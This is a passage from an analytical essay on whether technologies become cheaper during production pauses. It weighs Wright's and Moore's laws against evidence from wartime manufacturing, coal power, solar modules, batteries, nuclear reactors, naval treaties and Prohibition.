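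Other studies have reached firmer conclusions, but they disagree. Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law far superior to a time trend. They also mention 2016 work by Magee and others, which measured experience by the number of patents granted each year and found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. Some technologies also improve a great deal before anyone sells them, which is hard to explain by production experience. A forecaster who expects output to keep growing at its usual rate can use whichever law is more convenient, but a government considering a pause can't, because a pause would interrupt that growth.

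### A five-year halt

Suppose the cost of a product falls by 10% a year while its cumulative output grows by 25% a year. In logarithms, the annual rates are m = 0.105 and g = 0.223, so the Wright exponent is −0.47 and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by about 28%. Both laws fit this product exactly. Now suppose a government bans production for five years.

Under Moore's law, the cost keeps falling while nobody makes the product. When the ban ends, it is 0.9^5, or 59%, of its old level, the same as it would have been without the ban, so the overhang is full (k = 1). Under Wright's law, the cost stays at its old level because cumulative output has not changed, so there is no overhang on the day the ban ends. The same data from before the ban support both predictions.

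Moore's law is plausible here even though idle factories don't improve, because a maker who starts again after five years can buy better machines and materials and use ideas from other industries. The time trend in a cost series includes all such outside gains, including cheaper inputs, so arguing for an overhang in cost means arguing for a large time trend. Wright's law may underestimate costs after the halt, because it assumes that experience accumulates without loss, while in practice skilled workers leave and firms close. If a tenth of the accumulated experience disappeared each year, the cost after five years would be 28% higher than before the halt.

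The result of a real halt would also be hard to interpret, because costs are noisy. In Farmer and Lafond's basic model, the forecasting error after τ years has a standard deviation of about K·√(τ + τ²/m), where K measures the yearly noise in the logarithm of cost and m is here the number of past yearly changes used for the fit. Judging by their data, K is about 0.10 for a product whose cost falls by 10% a year. With 20 past changes and a five-year halt, the standard deviation is 0.25. A cost of 100% after the halt would then be about two standard deviations from the 59% that Moore's law predicts, just enough to reject a full overhang. A cost of 77%, halfway between the two laws' predictions on a log scale, would be only one standard deviation from each. Detecting a half overhang with the same confidence would take about four similar, independent cases, and Heninger found only one exogenous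 pause of any kind that was followed by faster growth.

The years after the halt can be misleading too. Suppose buyers have been waiting, and producers return at once to the output they would have reached without the ban. Their experience then grows much faster than before, because annual output is three times as large as when the ban began and cumulative output hasn't grown. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by 23% in the first year and 18% in the second, instead of the usual 10%. It is 12% above the old trend after five years and less than 4% above it after ten. On a graph this would look much like an overhang, although no input has improved and the product was no cheaper to make on the first day after the ban. The example is optimistic about sales, since the starting price is 69% higher than it would have been without the ban and would put off some buyers. Still, a rapid fall in cost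 back toward the old trend is not enough to show that people could have built a cheaper product as soon as the ban ended.

### Does output lower cost, or does cost raise output?

The exponent of −0.47 would support the prediction of no overhang only if experience had really caused the cost to fall. Nordhaus pointed out in 2014 that the cause can run the other way, since people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his argument in two equations. Cost falls at a rate a because of time, and by b percent for each one percent of growth in experience. Demand grows at a rate d for outside reasons, and by a further ε percent for each one percent fall in price. If price equals cost and everything grows steadily, a study that compares cost with cumulative output alone will estimate an exponent of

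β = −(a + b·d)/(a·ε + d).

The true exponent is −b, and β equals it only if a is zero, meaning that time has no effect of its own. Suppose instead that experience has no effect, so b is zero, and that the cost falls by 10% a year simply because time passes. Suppose also that demand grows by 12.5% a year for outside reasons and that each one percent fall in price raises sales by one percent. Output then grows by 25% a year, and the formula gives an exponent of −0.47. These figures are exactly the same as those for the product in the five-year halt, even though experience has done nothing here to lower the cost. A government that relied on the exponent would therefore expect no overhang from a ban, when the ban would in fact produce a full overhang.

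In ordinary data, experience and time move together, so adding a time trend to correct the problem often makes the estimates worse. Nordhaus found exponents that changed by more than a factor of ten when he included a trend. A better test would use a case in which output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost, ideally for hundreds of products at once.

### American war production

Lafond and colleagues found such a case in the United States during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the country went on to make about two thirds of the military equipment that both sides produced. Battlefield needs determined how much it made. A 1940 list of criteria for placing contracts included price, but the War Production Board's March 1942 list included only speed of delivery, careful use of the best facilities, and the choice of firms that needed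 little new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Most manufacturers were also working near capacity, so the government had little chance to move its orders to the cheapest ones.

This argument works better for war production as a whole than for individual items. The armed forces could choose the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and a company that performed well could hope for further orders. But the armed forces needed bombers, fighters, ships and ammunition together, and could not substitute one for another just because it had become cheaper. Wartime output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, which made the effect of experience easier to separate from the effect of time than in peacetime industries.

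Ford's M-20 armoured car shows the pattern. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 cars a month in September, then dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to its peak. The labour hours needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. Economies of scale can't explain this, because the hours should then have risen again when monthly output fell. Lafond and colleagues take it as a sign that experience matters, but the fall in hours fits a time trend equally well, since cumulative output kept growing as time passed. To separate the effect of experience from that of time, they had to compare many products whose output had followed different paths.

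They assembled three sets of data:

- The largest collection of time series gives monthly hours of labour per unit for 152 products or plants between 1940 and 1945. Of these, 124 concern aircraft, five concern ships, and 23 come from Ford's archives and had never been published.
- For 523 military products of all kinds, they combined monthly output with one unit cost from early in the war and one from near its end. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
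- Ten monthly indices track the prices in War Department contracts from January 1942 to August 1945, for the department as a whole and for its branches.

For most products, nobody knows how many units were made before the war, so the researchers estimated prewar output for broad categories. American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so the researchers credited each aircraft model in the second dataset with prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. For a night fighter with a wartime run of 680, that is 136 aircraft.

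They then explained the change in the logarithm of cost by the growth of experience and a constant time trend. The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in hours of labour, 60% of the fall in the unit costs of the 523 products, and 54% of the fall in contract prices. Experience accounted for most of the rest, and the current rate of output made almost no difference. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022), the later version in the *Journal of Economic History*, gives the same overall result, with time and experience "in roughly similar proportions".

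The 33% figure is the least useful for a study of average cost. It is based on hours of labour, which can fall when a factory buys more machines, and most of its series come from the fast-improving aircraft industry. In both sets with money costs or prices, time's share is slightly more than half. The estimated effect of experience in these two sets also fell by more than 40% once the researchers allowed for time, so relying on Wright's law alone would have overstated that effect considerably.

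The contract prices are weak evidence, however. The researchers based their estimate on seven indices, leaving out the one for the branch that bought clothing and other common goods because its prices had risen. When they gave each index its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error included their original estimate. Changing the assumptions about pre-war experience also often made time more important. They conclude that time's share could not plausibly exceed about 70%. The finding that both experience and time matter is much more secure than any exact division between them.

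### Machines, shipyards and the Flying Fortress

Closer studies of single products complicate the division. As Lafond and colleagues report, Kazuhiro Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that made the B-17 bomber and accounted for its machinery. He found that productivity stopped growing when the plant cut its output, and he rejected cumulative output as the source of the gains. Lafond and colleagues reply that this doesn't hold across their data, and the M-20 is an obvious counterexample. If Mishina is right about his plant, though, the result is a problem for both laws, because productivity stopped growing while cumulative output was still rising and time was still passing. A complete halt in a plant like this would probably leave no overhang from production methods.

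The Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built in great numbers, were long a standard example of learning by doing. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson used better data on the yards' equipment and found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning. Most of the gain in output per worker came from additional capital. This matters for a pause because a company that has missed five years of experience can still buy cranes and welding equipment when a ban ends, if it has the money and someone is making them. Where gains credited to experience really came from machinery, Wright's law will underestimate how quickly costs can fall after a halt.

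The time trend disappeared or even reversed when Bahk and Gort added the age of each plant's equipment to their 1993 analysis of factories. Their evidence suggests that costs fall over time largely because newer machines are better. A ban on one product leaves most makers of machine tools free to go on improving them, so this part of the trend can continue during the ban, as an overhang requires. But a factory benefits only when it buys the new machines, so its costs on the first day after a ban may be higher than the trend implies.

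### The halted product again

If time and experience each account for half of the fall in cost, the five-year ban removes the half due to experience. When the ban ends, the cost is then the square root of 0.59, or about 77%, of its old level. The old trend would have reached that level in two and a half years, so k is 0.5. The wartime estimates give a range of results around this figure, depending on which part of an estimate one carries over to the new product.

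| Wartime data | Time's share of the fall in cost | Cost after the halt with the same share | Experience exponent | Cost after the halt with the same exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour | 33% | 84% | −0.22 | 75% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 60% | 73% | −0.055 | 63% |
| Contract prices | 54% | 75% | −0.11 | 66% |

The results in the last column are lower because the split between experience and time depends on how fast output grows. Experience accounts for more of the fall in cost when output grows faster. In the wartime labour data, cumulative output rose by about 20% a month, while the product in the example takes a year to grow by that much. If its makers learned as much from each doubling as wartime manufacturers did, more of its 10% annual fall in cost would be due to time rather than learning, and the overhang would be larger. There is no strong reason to prefer the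 share to the exponent when applying the wartime results elsewhere, and for the 523 products the choice changes the answer by ten percentage points.

So 77% is an illustration, not a forecast. Lafond and colleagues stress that products differ widely, and that one should look at a product's own history before assuming that more output will make it cheaper. The wartime setting was also unusual. Contracts often covered a manufacturer's actual costs plus a fee, which gave it little reason to save money, and the government paid for research and new factories on a scale that no peacetime ban would bring. The time trend was above 20% a year in the labour data, but about 5% in the two sets of cost and price data.

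War production also differs from any technology that progresses mainly through new designs, because war factories mostly made large numbers of the same thing. The design of the B-17 was essentially frozen after the first 134 of 6,981 aircraft, and later versions made only small changes to fit new weapons. The wartime data therefore show how quickly people learn to make a given design more cheaply, but almost nothing about how quickly engineers could turn five years of better inputs into a new design.

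## Splitting a cost into the part due to the input and the part due to design

A bridge gets cheaper when steel does, even if its builders use the same drawings as before. A historian who measures progress by average cost would count this as progress in bridges. Average cost includes the price of the input, so it can keep falling after design stops improving, or rise while engineers are improving the design. A study of overhang that uses cost therefore has to separate the effect of input prices from the effect of design.

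Researchers do this by writing the cost as a formula with measurable terms and then dividing each change in cost among the terms. Take a footbridge that needs 10 tons of steel at $1,000 a ton, or $10,000 in all. Some years later steel costs $600 a ton and a better design needs only 5 tons, so the bill is $3,000. Cheaper steel alone would have saved $4,000 and the better design alone $5,000, but together they saved only $7,000, because the lower price applies to fewer tons. One solution is to split the overlap of $2,000 evenly. For a cost C = p·q, where p is the price and q the quantity used, this gives

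ΔC = (q + Δq/2)·Δp + (p + Δp/2)·Δq.

The first part, $3,000 of the saving, is due to the price of steel, and the second, $4,000, to the design.

Builders still using the old design would pay $6,000 at the new steel price. If the cost would otherwise have fallen by a constant percentage each year, $6,000 is 42% of the way from $10,000 to $3,000, which is close to the 43% of the saving credited to steel. These percentages match less closely when a cost has several components, so it is then safer to estimate an overhang by putting the new input price into the formula and leaving the design terms at their old values.

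### A century of coal-fired electricity

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, took apart the cost of electricity from American coal plants between 1882, roughly when the industry began, and 2006. Their formula for the cost of a kilowatt-hour as it leaves the plant is

cost = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy density × efficiency) + (construction cost × repayment rate) / (capacity factor × 8,760 hours).

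The middle term is the cost of fuel. Energy density is the heat in a pound of coal, and efficiency is the fraction of that heat the plant turns into electricity. The last term is the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity, spread over 30 years of loan payments and over the hours the plant runs. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output divided by what it would produce at full power all year.

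The cost, in 2006 money, fell 90% from about 30 cents in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970, then rose 57% by 2006. The table gives each term's share of the change. A negative share means the term moved the cost in the opposite direction to the overall change.

| Term | Share of the fall, 1902–1970 | Share of the rise, 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 55% | 1% |
| Capacity factor | 26% | −5% |
| Construction cost | 12% | 88% |
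| Operation and maintenance | 11% | 10% |
| Transport of coal | 3% | −16% |
| Price of coal | −2% | −5% |
| Energy density of coal | −4% | 14% |
| Interest rate | −1% | 13% |

Coal did not get cheaper, so its price contributed nothing to the fall in cost. Fuel became cheaper per kilowatt-hour because engineers raised efficiency from below 3% in the earliest plants to over 30% by the 1960s. Coal was essential throughout, but a ban on better plants would have left no overhang from cheaper coal.

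A quarter of the fall came from the capacity factor, which is not an input and is mostly not a feature of a plant's design. Early plants mainly supplied lighting, which customers needed for only a few hours a day, and the plants may also have needed frequent repairs. As people found more uses for electricity, the same plant could sell power for more of the day. This improvement could continue during a ban on new coal plants if other power stations served the growing demand. Costs would then drop when the ban ended, and changes in inputs and design alone would not explain the drop.

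The shares also depend on one another. Construction cost fell by a factor of 5.4 before 1970, but this accounts for only 12% of the total fall. McNerney and colleagues point out that its share would have been much larger if the other terms had not improved at the same time.

Average efficiency in the United States has stayed at about 32–34% since the 1960s, so the cost of fuel has since depended largely on the price of coal, which has no long-term trend. The researchers modelled the logarithm of each year's price as a multiple of the previous year's logarithm plus a constant and a random shock, and estimated the multiple at 0.956 ± 0.053. A multiple of 1 would make the price a random walk, which financial theory predicts for a freely traded commodity because traders would act on any predictable change until it disappeared. The multiple could also be slightly below 1, in which case the price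 would tend to return to an average. Under either model, the price doesn't fall steadily, so a paused industry would have no steady decline to benefit from.

McNerney and colleagues conclude that the price of coal puts a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity. By 2006, fuel and capital each made up a little under half of the cost, so electricity would have cost more than half as much even if plants had been free to build. Raising average efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%, and the industry can't repeat its original tenfold gain because efficiency can't exceed 100%. The price of coal therefore limits how far the cost of electricity can fall, even when coal is plentiful, and cheaper coal would lower that cost at once.

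A moving floor also makes the effects of a pause harder to see. Yearly shocks to the coal price have a standard deviation of about 8%, or about 18% over five years. Since coal is only part of the final cost, this would typically move the cost of electricity by about 6% in either direction during a five-year pause. But between 1968 and 1978, a decade that included an oil embargo and the threat of a miners' strike, coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64%. A historian comparing 1970 with 2006 would see almost none of this, because the price of coal was about the same in both years.

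### Solar modules and batteries

One input to solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, did get much cheaper. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that module costs fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Its model adds up the cost of silicon, other materials and running the factory, then divides the total by the module's power and by the share of production that isn't faulty. In the model, doubling a factory's size cuts its running costs per module by about 17%.

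Over the whole period, higher efficiency accounted for 23% of the fall in cost, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21%, cheaper silicon for 16%, using less silicon for 14%, and larger factories for 11%. The share due to larger factories rose from 8% before 2001 to 36% afterwards, when the typical plant grew from about 13 to 1,000 megawatts of modules a year.

Their formula can be used to estimate the overhang from silicon. With the 2001 silicon price and everything else as it was in 1980, a module would have cost $21.30 per watt. If costs had fallen by the same percentage each year, this would be about 16% of the way to the actual 2001 cost, or a little over three of the 21 years. The result depends on what counts as an input. Judging by the figures, other materials, such as glass and metal paste, became about three quarters cheaper per unit of area. Including them lowers the estimated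 cost to about $14 per watt and raises the gain to seven and a half years. But part of that saving came from better methods, such as recycling the slurry used to cut silicon, so a historian could reasonably count that part as design.

Silicon also shows how quickly an input can stop being independent of the technology that uses it. Before 2000, chip makers bought more than 80% of the world's purified silicon, and solar companies used wafers that the chip industry had rejected. A ban on solar modules then would have had little effect on the price of silicon. By 2012, solar companies used about 90% of the supply, so a ban would have removed the silicon makers' main customer. A shortage also raised silicon prices sharply between 2005 and 2008, so silicon would have been more expensive at the end of a ban that ended in those years than at the end of one that ended in 2001.

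The shares depend heavily on the formula. In an earlier study, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to them. Nemet assumed that all costs per module fell as factories grew, but Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. The difference matters for a pause because a company with enough money and customers could build a large factory soon after a ban ended, but might need years of research to raise efficiency.

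Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks the chance interactions of people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This doesn't undermine the arithmetic, which divides up a fall in cost that did occur. The objection is more serious for anyone using the arithmetic to work out what would have happened under a ban, since a ban might have prevented some of those interactions.

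Design also mattered more than materials prices for lithium-ion batteries. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) estimates that the cost of one common type of cell fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s. It attributes 38% of the fall to packing more charge into each cell, 18% to cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode), and 14% to costs other than materials. Between the two periods, average prices fell by 88% and estimated costs by 74%. Some of this gap may reflect profits, but the early cost data are sparse and mostly come from near 2000, when prices had already fallen a long way.

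pv magazine's *Behind the price drops in lithium-ion batteries* (2021) reports estimates that attribute 54% of the fall to research and development, 30% to economies of scale and only 2% to learning by doing. Experience accounted for roughly half of the gains in American war production, but that figure measures something broader. In the solar study, learning by doing covers only small improvements from repeating routine production, while the wartime estimates of experience include any saving that occurred as the total number of units made grew, whatever its source. Wartime factories also had much less freedom to change the product.

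### Why a better input may not fit the old design

Putting a new price into an old formula assumes that the rest of the product can stay the same. This is reasonable for cheaper silicon of the same quality, but a physically different input may force changes to other parts. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses a simple model to explain why links between components slow improvement.

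In the basic version, changing any component also changes the costs of d − 1 others. An inventor picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and the components linked to it, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. Suppose every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a component has no links and costs 0.1, 10% of attempts will improve it. If two linked components cost 0.1 each, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens in 2% of attempts. With three linked components at 0.1 each, the chance falls to 0.45%.

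After many attempts, the total cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts, γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and d is the number of components each change affects. When γ is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if the components are not linked (d = 1), but lowers it by only about 21% if each change affects three components (d = 3). The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

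When some components have more links than others, the one that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. The total cost then stays almost flat for long periods and drops suddenly when someone improves that component. A historian could mistake this pattern for a pause followed by an overhang, even though nobody banned anything and no input improved. The optical cables in Heninger's search fit this explanation well, because their late generation needed three design changes at once.

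The model is only suggestive. McNerney and colleagues propose ways to test it against the designs of real products but do not carry out the tests. The inventors in the model also try changes at random, while real engineers know something about which changes will work. If the model is broadly right, an input that forces changes in many linked parts will produce a smaller immediate jump than we would expect from the improvement in the input alone.

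### Components that learn in different places

A national pause raises a further problem, because the country may be able to import only some of the improvements made elsewhere. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examine this for water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They divide the cost of a plant into the stack, where the splitting happens; supporting equipment such as compressors and tanks; and the work of designing, permitting and building the plant. The last two together make up most of the capital cost.

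Their figures are projections and do not explain past costs. They assume that each doubling of cumulative capacity lowers the cost of stacks by 20% and of everything else by 10%, and then vary which types of stack share experience. Halving the cost of a newer type of stack, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt, takes about $60 billion of spending if its experience is pooled with that of an older type, but only $3 billion if its experience is counted separately. The newer type has only about 1 gigawatt of past capacity, which is much easier to double than the combined 24 gigawatts. The assumed rate of learning is the same in both cases, so the way a researcher groups components can matter more than the rate.

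To apply this to a pause, suppose a plant costs $100, with $40 for the stack, $30 for supporting equipment and $30 for design and construction. One country stops building such plants while the rest of the world doubles its cumulative capacity twice. If the country benefits from all the learning elsewhere, the plant costs $74 when it resumes. If design and construction improve only through local experience, the plant costs $80, and if supporting equipment does too, it costs $86. Atouife and Jenkins consider each of these assumptions defensible, though they think local learning is more likely for construction than for equipment. Their capital costs exclude electricity, whose price would limit how far the cost of hydrogen could fall, much as the price of coal does for coal-fired power.

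### Nuclear reactors and the factor of a million

Heninger uses the cost of nuclear reactors to argue that people don't expect overhangs in other technologies. In AI Impacts' search, he says American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. He took construction costs from a graph published by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus in 2016, fitted a line to the years 1963–1966, and extended it. If reactors returned to that line today, they would be about a million times cheaper than they are. Advocates of nuclear power expect looser rules to make reactors only about ten times cheaper, returning costs to 1960s levels. Heninger concludes that even these optimists do not predict a partial overhang.

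He concedes that extending the line to the present is probably unreasonable. The extended line implies that costs would have fallen by about 18% a year for 57 years, based on four years of data. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecasting errors gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If costs vary by about 20% a year around their trend, a 57-year forecast based on three yearly changes has a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of more than 800. Two standard deviations cover almost the whole factor of a million.

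The cost of materials is enough to rule out the extreme result without statistics. If a $10 billion reactor fell to a millionth of its present cost, it would cost $10,000, including all its steel, concrete and labour. If materials made up just 1% of the cost and did not get cheaper, no improvement in design or regulation could reduce the total by more than a factor of 100. One commenter on Heninger's post makes the same point, although they believe in a nuclear overhang.

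The trend for coal plants is more realistic. Their construction cost fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970, or about 2.5% a year. If reactors had improved at that rate since 1966, they would now cost about a quarter of what they did then. Advocates expect reactors to become ten times cheaper than today, which would only return costs to their old level, so their forecast still contains no overhang. A full overhang would make reactors about 40 times cheaper than today, so the forecast leaves out a factor of four rather than 100,000. The advocates' expectations are in any case weak evidence about what would happen.

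The factor of ten may be too high, because regulation of reactors might not explain the whole increase. The construction cost of American coal plants doubled between 1970 and 1987, though they were not subject to nuclear safety rules. McNerney and colleagues, who studied coal plants, mention new pollution controls, longer construction times and falling productivity in the building industry, but they consider the causes only partly understood. They cite estimates that sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost and cooling towers about 6%, far short of a doubling. Removing nuclear rules would not fix any problems that reactors share with other large construction projects.

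The commenter argues that reactors have a "design overhang", because engineers have developed several generations of better designs that companies have mostly not built. But the industry lacks the workforce, mines and factories it would have had if it had kept growing. The commenter therefore expects slow growth after deregulation while companies rebuild the industry, then faster growth, but not a full return to where nuclear power would have been. This is plausible, but the commenter gives no figures for how much the unused designs would save. If these designs need new supply chains, the first reactors could cost more than an estimate based on the design alone.

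Experience abroad offers some evidence that skills matter. Atouife and Jenkins note that reactor costs have risen over time globally, but that evidence from South Korea suggests local learning can succeed. A country that wanted the savings from such learning after a long pause might be able to buy a Korean design and some of the equipment, but it would still have to train people to build the plant on its own sites.

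## Quantity produced as the measure of progress

Output figures can cover a period when a technology is completely banned, because output is then recorded as zero, whereas cost figures have a gap. Output is also clearly linked to progress, because people buy more of a technology when it becomes cheap or useful enough.

But output also depends on things unrelated to how good the technology is, such as how much money buyers have. Governments decide how many warships they can afford and whether to allow beer sales. Once nearly everyone who wants a product has one, makers sell mostly replacements, however much they improve it. Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type* reports that American factories sold 7.9 million passenger cars in 1955 and 6.1 million in 1996, although cars improved a great deal between those years. Sales of trucks and buses rose from 1.2 million to 5.8 million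 over the same period, so part of the fall in car sales probably reflects a change in what people drove.

### Three ways to count

Quantity can mean the number of units made in a year (annual output), the number in use (the stock) or the number ever made (cumulative output). Suppose a factory has made 100 machines a year for 30 years, and each machine lasts exactly ten years. The government then halts production for three years. When the halt ends, the factory doubles its output until it has replaced the missing machines.

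| Year | Annual output | Stock at end of year | Cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 800 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 700 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 200 | 900 | 3,400 |
| 6 | 200 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 7 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,700 |

Annual output falls by 100%, the stock falls by 30%, and cumulative output stops growing. If the machines lasted twenty years, the stock would fall by only 15%. Neither the machines nor their inputs ever improve, yet cumulative output stays flat for three years, grows at twice its old rate for three more, and then returns to its old trend line, like the curve in Heninger's thought experiment. Deferred demand can therefore look like an overhang in output, as it can in cost.

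Annual output comes closest to measuring what factories can do, cumulative output stands in for experience in Wright's law, and an admiral cares about the stock. The stock can also change when ships change status, even if nobody builds or scraps any. Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Ship Force Levels* (2017) lists 189 active destroyers in July 1920 and 68 a year later, excluding another 208 that the Navy then kept in "reduced commission".

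### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the main naval powers, chiefly by tonnage. A commenter on Heninger's post proposed the treaty as an example of a pause, with American shipbuilding in the Second World War as the overhang. The commenter cited figures showing that the US Navy's total tonnage grew from about 1.96 million in 1940 to 11.27 million in 1945, about 5.8 times the 1940 figure.

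Heninger had not considered the treaty before. He looked into it with help from Bean, who writes the blog Naval Gazing, and decided the tonnage data were unreliable. According to Heninger, the dataset mixes warships with auxiliary ships and active ships with reserves, has some well-known dates wrong, and seems to be off by a factor of ten in places. He knew of no other dataset for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two. Taken at face value, the figures showed the pattern for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers.

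His dataset covers 1865 to 2011, the same years as the dataset published in *Power at Sea* (Crisher and Souva 2014). Crisher and Souva say they count only active warships. For 1906 to 1946, they include all aircraft carriers and submarines, but other ships only above a minimum size and armament. This seems to contradict Heninger's complaint about auxiliaries, but the 1945 figure of 11.27 million tons is hard to explain without them. In 1943, *Time* reported Navy figures that put the fleet's 613 warships at 2.2 million tons, or about 3,600 tons each. In August 1945 the Navy had 1,164 surface warships, carriers and submarines, which would total about 4.2 million tons at the 1943 average. The average would have to be well over twice as high to reach 11.27 million, but most of the fighting ships added since the end of 1943 were frigates, submarines and destroyers.

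The same Navy figures imply about 1.3 million tons of warships in 1940, so warship tonnage probably grew a little more than threefold by the end of the war. Growth in official ship counts also varied widely by type of ship.

| US Navy, active ships | June 1940 | August 1945 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ships | 478 | 6,768 | 14 times |
| Fleet carriers | 6 | 28 | 4.7 times |
| Surface warships other than carriers | 237 | 833 | 3.5 times |
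| Battleships | 15 | 23 | 1.5 times |

More than a third of the ships in the 1945 total were amphibious vessels, which the 1940 count does not include. Wartime newspapers also had to choose which ships to count. In September 1943, Press Association's *Increase in U.S. Navy* reported that the navy had grown more than 13-fold in three years, but that figure counted every vessel, and the number of fighting ships had risen by only 60%. A newer version of the tonnage dataset, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), adds measures of fleet composition, which should help researchers avoid mixing such different ships.

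### What made the Navy grow

Heninger's second objection would apply even to perfect data. He argues that the tonnage of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on the international situation, so rising tonnage mainly means the country is spending more of its income on ships.

American records support him. GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy* reproduces an official wartime account that attributes the additions to the fleet from 1933 onwards to the worsening diplomatic situation and then the war in Europe. In July 1940, just after the fall of France, Congress voted to increase combat tonnage by about 70%. *Sea Power*, a study of more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, finds that naval power moves in cycles, with periodic bursts of competition. So a quiet period followed by a building boom is normal for navies and doesn't need a treaty to explain it.

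The treaty may not have been the main limit on American shipbuilding. The number of active battleships fell from 39 in November 1918 to 19 in July 1922, a year before the treaty came into force, as the country returned to a peacetime budget. In 1934 Congress authorised the Navy to build up to the treaty limits but did not provide the money, so a shortage of funds was keeping the fleet smaller than the treaty allowed. Such a shortage is exogenous in Heninger's sense, but the growth after it ends reflects how much funding has been provided, whatever has happened to the inputs.

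The US Navy grew from 140 active ships at the end of 1900 to 245 at the end of 1916, or about 3.6% a year. If that trend had continued, it would have had about 670 ships in August 1945, a tenth of the actual number. By June 1948 it was down to 737, almost exactly on the trend. If better inputs had caused the wartime growth, the Navy would have stayed on its old trend after reaching it. Instead, it grew far past the trend because of World War II and shrank back because the war ended.

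The quiet years had also damaged the shipbuilding industry. According to GG Archives' *Our Navy in World War II* (1945), which reproduces a Navy brochure, the industry took nearly four years to regain the organisations, skilled workers and building sites needed for large-scale construction. The yards later became faster, finishing the 45,000-ton battleship New Jersey in 26% less time than the 35,000-ton Washington. This is evidence of progress in production, but the yards made that progress while they were building, so it had not built up during the quiet years.

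### Carriers and their aircraft

The reader who proposed the case replied that total tonnage doesn't matter because aircraft carriers decided the naval war. While the United States built few ships, aircraft designers in several countries kept improving carrier planes, moving from biplanes to monoplanes with larger engines and better ways of attacking ships. On this view, the aircraft are the input that improved during the pause. This is the best part of the argument, because output figures alone don't identify such an input.

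The reader's carrier count is less convincing because it divides wartime output by the prewar stock. The reader counted each small escort carrier as 30% of a fleet carrier and calculated an increase from 7.3 carriers before the war to 61.2 in 1945, or 8.4 times. But 61.2 is the weighted number built during the war. *United States Navy at War* (King 1945) reports similar output, 27 carriers and 110 escort carriers, and the loss of five carriers and six escort carriers. When Japan surrendered, the Navy had 28 fleet carriers and 71 escort carriers in service, or about 49 on the reader's scale, which is 6.8 times the prewar figure.

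Carrier building was not clearly paused. The Navy had no carriers in 1923, three in 1928 and seven in December 1941. Another reader objected that carriers were vulnerable and that planes had trouble sinking battleships. The reader also doubted that the United States would have had more than thirty fleet carriers in 1945 without the treaties or the war. King, who commanded the fleet, held a partly similar view. He thought the carrier had become vital but was so vulnerable that it needed the support of all other types of ship.

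Better aircraft may explain why the Navy built so many carriers in place of battleships, but not why it built so many ships overall. To measure the gain from the aircraft, a historian would need to know how much more effective a 1941 carrier became when it carried 1945 planes, which can't be worked out from the number of carriers.

### Alcohol before and after Prohibition

Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, looks more promising because the law banned a product and later allowed it again. Industrial methods improved in the meantime and other countries continued to make alcohol, so Heninger thought an overhang might have developed. In AI Impacts' search, he explains that he lacked usable cost data because record-keeping had changed. Officials mostly recorded wholesale prices of particular drinks before Prohibition, and total spending or production afterwards. Continuous series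 exist for ethyl alcohol, but the government never banned it. His evidence that alcohol gets cheaper over time covers only 2000 to 2023, when the price of alcohol for drinking at home rose by 44% while costs overall rose by 79%, so it is weak evidence about the trend before 1920.

Heninger therefore used consumption instead. People drank less just after Prohibition than before it, and he took this as a sign that the cost of alcohol had not fallen much by the time the ban ended.

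Nobody kept full records of illegal drinking, so figures for consumption during Prohibition are estimates. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. If deaths from liver disease or arrests for drunkenness rise and fall with drinking in ordinary years, they give some idea of how much people drank when sales were illegal. By these estimates, consumption fell to about 30% of its previous level at the start of Prohibition and recovered to 60–70% within several years. It barely changed immediately after repeal, then returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level over the following decade.

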